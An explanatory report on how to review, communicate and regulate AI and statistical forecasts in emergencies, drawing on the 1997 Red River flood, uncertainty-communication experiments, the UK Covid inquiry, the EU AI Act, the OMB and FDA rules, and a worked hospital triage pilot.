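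Training reviewers on a model's known failures gives them something specific to look for. Forecasters who know that the European Centre's AI model underestimates wind speeds can discount its intensity forecasts while still using its tracks. In August 2026, the Centre itself began correcting the model's output. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the single-run model's intensity error to about a third of its previous level, according to Local 10, but it did not yet cover the ensembles that forecasters rely on more.

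Such lessons go out of date. Lowry says in the same report that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, whereas physics-based models change at most once a year. A forecaster who keeps adding 20 knots to the forecasts of a model that no longer needs the correction will introduce an error. The training should therefore name the model version it applies to. It should also include cases in which the model was right and experienced reviewers were tempted to overrule it, since people who study only failures may learn to distrust everything the model produces.

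Hurricane forecasters find out within five days whether they were right to overrule a model, but a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. To give her the same chance to learn, the hospital would have to record her first judgement, the model's answer and the final decision, and show her the outcome once it is known. After a few hundred cases, the hospital could see which kinds of correction help patients and which do harm, and change what it asks reviewers to do.

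## How should uncertainty be told to the person who decides?

A forecast that experts have reviewed carefully can still fail to help if the person who decides misreads it. In February 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The Army Corps of Engineers recommended levees of 52 feet, three feet above the forecast. In April the river rose to 54.35 feet, and levees failed on both sides. The National Weather Service (1998) put the damage along the American part of the river at about $4 billion.

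### Two failures at Grand Forks

The forecast itself was part of the problem. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, forecasters calculated a crest of 47.5 feet with no further rain or snow and 49 feet with a normal amount. They did not calculate a crest for more than the normal amount. Then a blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought the equivalent of one to three inches of rain.

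Forecasters also had to convert the expected flow of water into a river level, using a curve fitted to past measurements. Their software extended this curve beyond the highest flow anyone had measured. A later analysis found that the result was about 3.8 feet too low. The river's very gentle slope accounted for 2.0 feet of the error and the city's bridges for 0.8. The method was weakest outside the range of its data, as the AI weather models were on record-breaking days.

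The other failure was that people misunderstood the number. The 49-foot figure was roughly a median, so the river had about an even chance of going higher. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of the official review, counts 12 years with such an outlook, including 1997, and the river reached or passed the higher figure in six of them. Before the flood, anyone could have checked the record and found that this had happened in five of 11 such years.

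But many people took 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest possible levels. When forecasters later issued a specific crest forecast, some readers treated it as a maximum, some treated it as certain, and others allowed for an error of 2% to 10%. Even adding 10% to 49 feet gives 53.9 feet, about half a foot below the actual crest.

The Weather Service made this worse by repeating the number. Its timeline of the flood lists 14 statements between 27 February and 13 April that gave 49 feet. On 6 April, forecasters dropped the condition "with normal precipitation" because more than that had already fallen, but they kept the forecast at 49 feet. They were waiting for new snow measurements, while the public expected the forecast to rise straight after the blizzard and took the unchanged figure as a sign of confidence. The figure was also only 0.2 feet above the record set in 1979, in a flood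 the city had survived, so many people felt ready for it.

From 14 April, the forecast rose from 50 feet to 54 in just over four days. Each small increase encouraged crews to add one more foot to the levees, until it was too late to move people and equipment to protect critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53 feet.

Red River forecasters could have told the city in February that the river had an even chance of rising above 49 feet, and might exceed that by several feet. This would have given officials a reason to build higher or to plan earlier for the levees to fail. Forecasters knew that the river level for a given flow varied. At 30,000 cubic feet per second, it had ranged from 36 to 40 feet. But better communication could not have corrected the forecast itself. The software could not calculate probabilities, so nobody could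 have given a reliable probability of the river reaching 54 feet. Ten years later, a Weather Service official told MPR News for *Lessons from the flood* (2007) that forecasters now stressed uncertainty more strongly.

### When a small chance is enough

The most likely outcome is often the wrong thing to plan for. Suppose a town can spend C on flood protection that prevents a loss of L, and the chance of a flood is p. If the town does nothing, its average loss is p × L. Protection is cheaper on average when

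p × L > C, or p > C / L

If protection costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million, the threshold is 5%. If the chance of a flood is 10% each year, a forecaster who reports "no flood expected" will be right nine times out of ten. But over ten years, a town that relies on that forecast will lose $20 million on average, while protecting itself every year would cost $10 million.

The forecaster cannot solve this by choosing a better cut-off, because readers have different thresholds for acting. The owner of an empty field may need a 60% chance of flooding before acting, while a hospital that has to move its patients may need only 2%. Both can use the same probability, but a single "flood" or "no flood" forecast would mislead at least one of them whenever the chance was between 2% and 60%.

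The rule rests on several assumptions, and the threshold changes when they fail. The table keeps the costs of $1 million and $20 million.

| Assumption | If it is false | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Protection prevents the whole loss | It prevents only 60% of it | The threshold rises to 8.3% |
| A false alarm costs only the protection | It also does $500,000 worth of harm to public trust | The threshold rises to 7.3% |
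| Only the average cost matters | A loss of $20 million would bankrupt the town | The town should act below 5% |
| The stated probability is right | Forecasters say 4% when the true chance is 8% | The town does nothing when it should act |
| The town must decide now | It can wait a day for a better forecast | It may be right to wait, even above 5% |

Waiting can help if the next forecast will come in time to act on it. Suppose the chance is 10% today, and tomorrow's forecast will raise it to 50% one time in five and lower it to zero otherwise. If rushed protection tomorrow costs $1.5 million, a town that waits will spend $300,000 on average, compared with $1 million if it acts today. If tomorrow is too late to build anything, waiting costs $2 million on average and the town should act now. An official therefore needs to know when the next forecast is due and how much it is likely to reduce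 the uncertainty.

A prediction interval does not give the governor the probability needed to apply this rule. The invented forecast for the northern region has a 95% interval of 90 to 210 intensive care beds, which implies about a 2.5% chance of needing more than 210. If the region has 150 beds, the governor needs to know the chance of needing more than 150. Somebody has to calculate that chance from the model's full set of quantiles and include it in the advice.

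### Do ranges cost trust?

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting the numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people in Britain. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

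| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made little difference, but the sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point. Across the first four experiments combined, ranges reduced trust in the number slightly (by 0.15 standard deviations), while explicit sentences reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

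Some formats failed to convey any uncertainty. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" considered the number as certain as readers who saw "116,000" did. People also had trouble judging how wide a range was. In one experiment, readers thought a number was about equally uncertain whether they saw the narrowest range or the widest, which was four times as wide. A governor who reads "90 to 210 beds" may need something to compare it with, such as last week's range or the number of beds available.

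The results were less consistent for other numerical formats. Writing "±99,000" after an unemployment figure significantly reduced trust in the number, but writing the same range as "between 17,000 and 215,000" did not. In a later experiment on migration, "±33,000" had no significant effect. Van der Bles and colleagues recommend a central estimate with a numerical range, which was the safest format overall.

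These experiments are reassuring, but they are only indirect evidence for emergencies. The participants read about facts that had already been measured, such as unemployment, and the researchers note that people may find uncertainty about the future harder. The participants were also members of the public rather than governors, and they had no decisions to make. The BBC readers had chosen to take part. Showing uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments, so an agency should not expect its honesty to increase trust straight away.

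### Do probabilities improve decisions?

Joslyn and LeClerc tested decisions more directly in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). Volunteers played the manager of a road maintenance company and chose whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also received an estimate of its uncertainty, and others received advice on whether to salt.

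People who saw the uncertainty estimates made better decisions overall than people who saw only the temperature. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. They also trusted the forecast more. As the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became more reluctant to act on them, but this effect was weaker among people who saw the uncertainty estimates.

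The gain in trust conflicts with the British results, perhaps because the experiments were designed differently. Van der Bles and colleagues' participants saw a figure once and never learned whether it was right, while the people playing road managers made a series of decisions and saw what happened. If the road freezes, a forecast of 1 °C looks wrong, but freezing is consistent with a forecast that gave it a 30% chance. An agency that issues forecasts every week is more like the second experiment, so its ranges may earn trust over time. But playing a road manager is much easier than running an emergency response, and neither study can show how a tired governor would react.

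Numbers and pictures can also mislead. The hurricane cone shows where the centre of a storm may go, and the centre stays inside it only about two times in three. In *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (2007), Broad and colleagues describe how people focused on the line down the middle of the cone, or thought they were safe outside it. In 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore near Punta Gorda and surprised many residents, even though they lived inside the cone.

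The cone on a hurricane forecast map widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain. Ruginski and colleagues found in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (2016) that people tended to think the storm itself was growing. Drawing many possible tracks instead of a cone avoids that mistake but introduces another. In an experiment by Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), people expected more damage at a place when one of the drawn tracks happened to cross it. An agency therefore has to test a new picture on its readers, even if the old one was clearly bad.

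### What does "likely" mean?

Van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people interpret words such as "likely" very differently. Choosing words over numbers to avoid claiming too much precision can therefore cause misunderstanding. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

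Publishing definitions of probability phrases may not be enough to make readers interpret them as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Even when people could consult the definitions, they often interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the definitions when each sentence gave the numbers beside the words.

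Under the cost-loss rule, misreading a word like "unlikely" can change a decision. Suppose a town should build its flood defences if the probability of a flood is above 5%. If a reviewer writes that a flood is "unlikely", meaning 15%, and the mayor takes it to mean 3%, the mayor will not build them, even though the reviewer's estimate is above 5%.

People can still disagree about what a numerical range means. Van der Bles and colleagues mention research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they read a range, for example by leading them to think the truth probably lay near one end. In their own work, however, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. For now, it is best to give the probability as a number, add a word such as "likely" if it makes the sentence easier to read, and state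 whether values near the middle of the range are more likely than those at the ends.

### Britain's worst case

A government can also plan for uncertainty with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of an emergency. Britain used such scenarios in its national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) compares. The scenarios help departments work out how many ventilators or graves might be needed, and the assessments also rate how likely each scenario is. But to apply the cost-loss rule once a particular virus is spreading, a minister needs to know how likely the worst case has become, and a rating made before the emergency does not provide that figure.

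By late February 2020, some of the modellers expected something like the worst case. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that it was clear to the group by then that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service. Laura Oliver reports in openDemocracy that a lawyer asked Medley why the group had not just said so. The minutes of the 25 February meeting of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, contained only a call for "reasonable worst-case planning". Medley replied that the lawyer should ask the people who wrote the minutes. He also said that civil servants would have known of the modellers' concern, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*.

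If Medley's account is right, the phrase "worst case" made an outcome sound unlikely when modellers in fact expected it. He gave his evidence more than three years later, though, and people often remember having been surer than they were. SAGE could have avoided the ambiguity by writing, for example, "without new restrictions, most of us think this will happen".

Better wording might not have changed what ministers did. Baroness Hallett concludes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four UK governments knew the worst case included infection of up to 80% of the population and very many deaths. She says they failed to act in time, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. Even a 5% chance of such a loss would justify cheap preparations such as expanding testing, so ministers had enough information to begin some of the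 work in February, however vague the minutes were. The UK Government's response to her report lists a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy among the problems.

SAGE's minutes also left little room for recording disagreement. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, traces their form to a 2010 review, which recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Officials could attend the meetings as observers and report on the debate, but Hallett says decision makers should rely on the formal documents. That is sensible, because an observer may remember only the most striking remark. But an objection missing from the minutes then has no reliable way of reaching the minister. Adding two sentences on who disagreed and why would solve most of this problem and keep the statement short.

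Ministers' questions also caused trouble. Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Inquiry that they were often "too granular for the evidence that was available". John Edmunds, a modeller, said his group was slow to model a lockdown in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Hallett recommends clearer requests and objectives. A minister could give both by telling modellers what she must decide, by when, and what level of risk would change her mind.

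Even the Inquiry reduced a scenario to a single number. Hallett states that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or approximately 23,000, but she gives no range. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that two critics, Heneghan and Jefferson, say this presents a "what if" as fact.

They have a point about the missing range. If the number of people infected when a lockdown starts determines the size of the wave, locking down a week earlier prevents 59% of deaths when infections double every five and a half days, and 80% when they double every three days. Both doubling times had supporters in March 2020. The Inquiry's figure is lower than either percentage, possibly because people were already reducing contact before the lockdown. This casts little doubt on the conclusion that an earlier lockdown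 would have saved many lives, but the number depends heavily on the assumptions.

### When a language model writes the advice

The person who reads an AI system's output may know little about how the system can go wrong. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examines this problem in British intelligence work, drawing on research across assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and government departments. It concludes that AI is valuable to analysts but can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence, and that analysts may find the limits of AI-based findings hard to judge and explain. It recommends giving decision makers technical information in layers, with the essentials first and more detail for those who want it, and offering short expert briefings before major decisions.

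That advice fits a health department well. A governor needs to know that a neural network's last five ranges were too low, but she doesn't need to know how the network works. But the Turing study relied largely on the views of people in the field, so it is better evidence about what they find difficult than about which format leads to better decisions.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with the model's explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's judgements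 did.

When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved on both counts. The experiments used older models and general knowledge questions, so the size of the error may differ for a current model that drafts a situation report. But there is no obvious reason for a newer model's more fluent text to make readers more careful.

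The uncertainty has to be stated explicitly. A language model may well write "an estimated 140 beds", and van der Bles and colleagues found that "estimated" conveyed no uncertainty. An agency can avoid this by using a fixed form, in which software copies the range and the probabilities from the forecasting system and the language model writes only the short passages around them. A length limit on those passages would also keep a long, fluent explanation from making a weak forecast look strong.

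### If the leader wants one number

Leaders often ask for a single number, and they have good reasons. A governor may have two minutes to read the advice, and then she must either open the extra beds or leave them closed. Campbell and colleagues point out that emergencies can shift decisions to elected officials with no formal training in public health. A page of percentages could make it harder for these officials to act.

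Yet readers differ in how much detail they want. When the Weather Service interviewed people after the Grand Forks flood, some wanted one best estimate, some wanted a range and some wanted a full set of probabilities. Others wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Wahl, 2007) describes a trade-off between the desire for certainty and the risk of missing an event. An analyst who gives only the central estimate has made that trade-off for the governor, probably without either of them noticing.

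If a leader wants one number, advisers can give the probability of crossing the threshold. "There is a 37% chance that we will run out of beds" is as short as "we will need 140 beds", and it bears directly on the decision.

The median is usually the wrong number to give the person deciding how many beds to prepare. Suppose each extra bed costs $15,000 to prepare, and each bed that is needed but missing does harm that the department values at $100,000. Preparing one more bed is then worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 15%, so the right number is the one that demand has a 15% chance of exceeding. For the northern region's forecast, that is about 174 beds, compared with a median of 140. The analyst should explain that 174 already includes a safety margin, so that nobody further up adds another.

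### A briefing on one page

The briefing below applies these findings to the northern region, where a new strain of influenza is spreading. The governor has to decide by 5 p.m. on Monday whether to open 50 extra intensive care beds. Before the season, her officials agreed that opening them would cost $1.5 million and valued the harm from running out of beds at $10 million, so the threshold for opening them is a 15% chance of running out. All the figures are invented.

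| Item | Northern region, Monday, 3 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open 50 extra intensive care beds. We need an answer by 5 p.m. today. |
| Forecast | 90 to 210 occupied beds in three weeks (95% range). There is an even chance of more than 140. The region has 150 beds. Last week's range was 80 to 160. |
| Chance of running out | 37% with the present 150 beds. We agreed to open more beds if this passed 15%. With 50 extra beds, the chance is 4%. |
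| What the range leaves out | Sunday's counts from three hospitals, any decision to close schools, and the possibility that the new strain is more severe than last year's. |
| Recent record | Outcomes for 20 earlier regional forecasts arrived in the last four weeks. The 95% ranges contained 15 of them. The other five were all above the range, so both chances given above are probably too low. |
| Reviewers | Five of seven accept the forecast. Two expect about 170 beds, because older patients are staying longer. |
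| Advice | Open the beds. Both groups of reviewers support this. |
| Next update | Thursday, 3 p.m., with the missing hospitals included. We will call sooner if the region admits more than 25 patients to intensive care in a day. |

The range comes before the central estimate so that 140 does not become the number everyone remembers. The phrase "an even chance of more than 140" is included because people at Grand Forks mistook a median for a maximum. Including last week's range shows the governor that the forecast has become higher and less certain, which she might not notice from the new range alone.

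The dissent is useful because it includes a number and a reason. If the two reviewers are right about 170 beds and the forecast is still equally uncertain, the chance of needing more than 150 is about 73% instead of 37%. Both figures are above the threshold, so the governor does not have to settle the disagreement before she acts. If the main forecast had given a 10% chance, the disagreement would have mattered a great deal, and she could have spent her remaining time on it.

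The recent record matters more for the 4% chance of needing more than 200 beds. About one outcome in 40 should fall above a 95% range, but lately one in four has. If the northern forecast is as overconfident as the others, the real chance could be 25% or higher. This estimate is rough, because the five misses may all have come from the same wave. It is still a good reason to ask hospitals in the south today how many patients they could take, since asking requires little effort and can be reversed.

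The last row shows how long the governor will have to rely on this forecast. Campbell and colleagues recommend warning the public that information may change, and plans with it. The same warning helps officials. If Thursday's forecast is again 90 to 210, the briefing should make clear whether new data support it or the department is still waiting for new data. The Weather Service did not make that clear in the week after the blizzard.

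The department should test the page on a few officials before the season starts. It could ask them how likely the region is to need more than 150 beds, whether 210 is the most it could need, and what they would do. If three out of ten think 210 is a maximum, the department should change the wording to "there is a small chance of more than 210" and test it again on different people.

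## What do the rules require, and what do they relax in an emergency?

The law may decide whether a health department can use a model, who has to monitor it and who must stop using it when it fails. The department can still choose how to brief its governor. The European Union and the US federal government both require the AI systems they consider most dangerous to be monitored and to have a person who can intervene. Neither specifies how often to check. The EU's exception relaxes the approval procedure, whereas a US federal agency can waive the monitoring requirement itself.

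### Europe's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, including software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending out ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages patients in emergency care. The list does not include forecasts of a region's intensive care beds, although a bad forecast could affect more patients than a single hospital's triage score.

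The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
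| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use, and tell the provider and the national authority, on having reason to think the system presents a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |

These are the duties in the 2024 text. Anyone preparing to comply should use an amended version, such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the additions and deletions.

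The duty to suspend applies before harm is proven, which suits an emergency. But it could also force a bad decision, because a degraded model can still be better than none, as in the earlier sepsis example. Under EU product-safety law, only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable count, which leaves some room for judgement. To exercise that judgement, a hospital needs to know how well its staff perform without the model.

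None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. A European hospital that adopts a triage model this winter therefore has no duties under Articles 14 and 26, although laws on medical devices and data protection still apply.

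The Omnibus also softened a training duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Europe's emergency exception

Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a system earlier for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment.

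When there is an imminent threat to life, civil protection and law-enforcement authorities may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard its outputs. This does little for triage, because staff may already have sent patients home based on those outputs.

Under the 2024 text, the authority may grant the exception only after concluding that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. For a stand-alone triage system, the provider ordinarily carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. An authority that has to reach its own conclusion within days may need much of the same evidence, so the exception might save little time. If the system is part of a product such as a medical device, the Act refers the provider to the emergency exception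 in that product's own law.

### American federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set the main American rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The rules cover AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf, so they apply to a veterans' hospital but not to a private hospital or a state health department running its own model.

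The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Under the memorandum, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or for the diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment of patients. An agency must test such a system before use and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. A named official then signs to accept the risk.

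While an AI system is in use, the agency must monitor for changes in the system, its data or the context in which people use it. This is close to a legal duty to look for drift. The agency must also train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, add a fail-safe. It must safely discontinue any use that does not comply, and it needs a plan for stopping a system that performs badly.

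The memorandum has no separate exemption for emergencies, but an agency that needs to move quickly can run a pilot or use a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration and certified by the agency's chief AI officer, and it should follow the minimum practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

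A waiver can cover any of the practices, including monitoring and human oversight, which goes further than Article 46. OMB might not learn of a waiver until a month into an epidemic wave. Individual agencies can be stricter. The National Archives, for example, grants waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

### How agencies have applied the memorandum

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions, so outsiders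 could not check whether they had followed the rules.

Agencies had rarely used waivers. Some had instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removes all the minimum practices at once. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management gave its view of what separates high-impact systems from others in guidance on federal hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record, but it is if the official merely ratifies the output.

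If a federal hospital applied that reading to triage, the rules could exempt its model on a quiet day, when doctors assess every patient themselves, but cover it during a surge, when they glance at the model's score and agree. The duty to monitor would then begin when staff had no time to set up the monitoring, so the hospital would do better to treat the model as high-impact from the start.

Homeland Security's AI directive, in effect since September, now lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and that waivers need no independent review or expiry date.

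The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) chief AI officer can now waive limits on the department's use of AI, but a waiver must still be consistent with law and governmentwide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. OMB's conditions should therefore still protect the minimum practices. The new power matters more for limits that DHS set itself, such as its ban on denying government benefits solely because of an AI output. Waiving that ban after a hurricane could affect people applying for disaster aid.

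A search for later federal rules should also include the term "SI". National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains that an order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in most official documents. For now, the two terms cover the same systems.

### The Food and Drug Administration

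The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, so its decisions also affect private hospitals. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it authorise an unapproved product for emergency use once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. In 2020 the FDA authorised CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive care patients will deteriorate.

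"May be effective" is a lower standard than the FDA normally applies. In return, the agency can require the supplier to keep records and report harm, and it can revise or revoke the authorisation as evidence arrives.

The FDA is still deciding what to measure after ordinary AI devices are sold. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on which performance measures and data sources to use and what should trigger a closer look at a device, but the request created no duties. In a 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues write that most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust monitoring, and they urge policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide it. They have a stake in the issue because they developed the Stanford monitor described earlier, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone choosing that monitor.

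### What nobody has settled

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a survey titled *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The workshops included 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. The survey divides monitoring into six categories, and the examples in the table apply them to a triage model.

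| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | How many intensive care patients it had ranked as urgent |
| Operational | Is the service consistently available? | Minutes without a score |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | How often nurses override it, and why |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Attempts to alter its inputs |
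| Compliance | Does its use follow the rules? | Missing logs or overdue reports |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether patients from poorer districts wait longer |

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. Participants asked whether checks should follow the calendar or particular events, and whether "continuous" really means continuous. They also hadn't agreed on how to divide the work between automated checks and people. One paper in the review warns that people may not keep up with live monitoring at scale, while others report that the correct answers needed for automated checks are often late, costly or missing.

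The survey sets no requirements. It focuses on generative AI, and its workshop evidence consists of notes on what invited participants said. Still, it shows why the legal texts are vague. OMB requires "periodic human review", which a yearly review might satisfy.

A hospital can set its own interval between checks by considering how fast harm would build up. If a fault put six patients a day in the wrong order, it could affect 42 patients before a weekly check found it, compared with about six before a daily check. Software can check the inputs every hour, while people check a daily sample of cases.

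### Should an emergency loosen the checks or tighten them?

If a model works, delaying its use leads to more deaths, which is a reason to relax the checks before use. But there is also reason to check the model more during use, because less is known about a new disease at the start. Both arguments can be right because they apply to different stages.

Suppose a triage model would prevent serious harm to two patients a day if it works and cause serious harm to three a day if it does not. A full test would take four weeks. The table shows the average number of patients spared harm over those four weeks.

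| Choice | 80% chance that the model works | 50% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the full test | 0 | 0 |
| Start now without monitoring | 28 | −14 |
| Start now and stop after 7 days if it is harmful | 40.6 | 17.5 |
| Run it hidden for 2 days, which exposes half of harmful models, then start with the same monitoring | 39.5 | 20.8 |

If the model has an even chance of working, starting without monitoring does more harm than waiting, but starting with monitoring is much better than either. The two-day trial is worth the delay only when there is serious doubt about the model. An official who relaxes the trial requirement therefore has more reason to insist on monitoring, and waiving both is hard to justify.

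The calculation assumes that the hospital can recognise a harmful model within a week and never stops a good one by mistake. If the only outcome the hospital records is death within 28 days, the third row becomes the same as the second. Early use should depend on recording an outcome that is known sooner, such as admission to intensive care within 24 hours.

Monitoring may also fail in practice, because the staff who promised to do it may be busy treating patients. Once a ward has organised its work around a model's score, it is harder to stop using the score than it would have been not to start. An emergency permission can therefore be set to end automatically on a fixed date, or sooner if the monitoring reports stop.

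### A triage model in one week

Suppose a new strain of influenza is filling a hospital, and its managers want to start using a supplier's triage model within a week. The model ranks emergency patients by their risk of needing intensive care. The table applies the 2024 text of the AI Act and the OMB memorandum to this case.

| Question | European hospital, January 2028 | US veterans' hospital, January 2027 |
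|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Yes, as emergency patient triage | Presumably, as patient risk assessment |
| What is the fastest route? | The supplier completes its assessment, or the authority grants a temporary authorisation | The chief AI officer certifies a pilot or waives particular practices |
| Who monitors it? | The hospital and the supplier | The Department of Veterans Affairs |
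| Who can intervene? | Staff with the training and authority to override it | Trained operators, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Who must stop it? | The hospital, if it has reason to think the model presents a risk | The department, if the use does not comply and no waiver or pilot exemption applies |

If the model counts as a medical device, device law also applies. The AI Act's high-risk duties might then not begin until August 2028 for the European hospital, but it would need device law's own emergency exception to use an unapproved model. The memorandum doesn't cover a private American hospital, which mainly needs to know whether the FDA has cleared or authorised the software. A supplier whose software needs clearance is unlikely to get it in a week unless an emergency declaration covers the software.

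A four-week pilot in one emergency department suits the veterans' hospital better than a waiver, because it limits how many patients a bad model can affect. The hospital could run the model on Tuesday and Wednesday without showing staff its output. If 200 patients arrive each day and 5% need intensive care, the two days would give about 20 cases. If the model ranks 16 of them as urgent, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 56% to 94%. That is enough data to reject a model that misses most cases, but too little to show that the model is better than the nurses.

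On Thursday the managers would name the person on each shift who can stop the model, and make sure the reviewers have prepared. From Monday, nurses would triage each patient before seeing the score, and they could use the score to move a patient up the queue but not down. Moving a patient up would make others wait longer, so the hospital would have to monitor their waiting times too.

The pilot would end after four weeks unless the chief AI officer certified it again. By then the hospital would have records of about 5,600 patients, including about 280 who had needed intensive care. It could use this evidence, which nobody had on the first Monday, to decide whether to continue.
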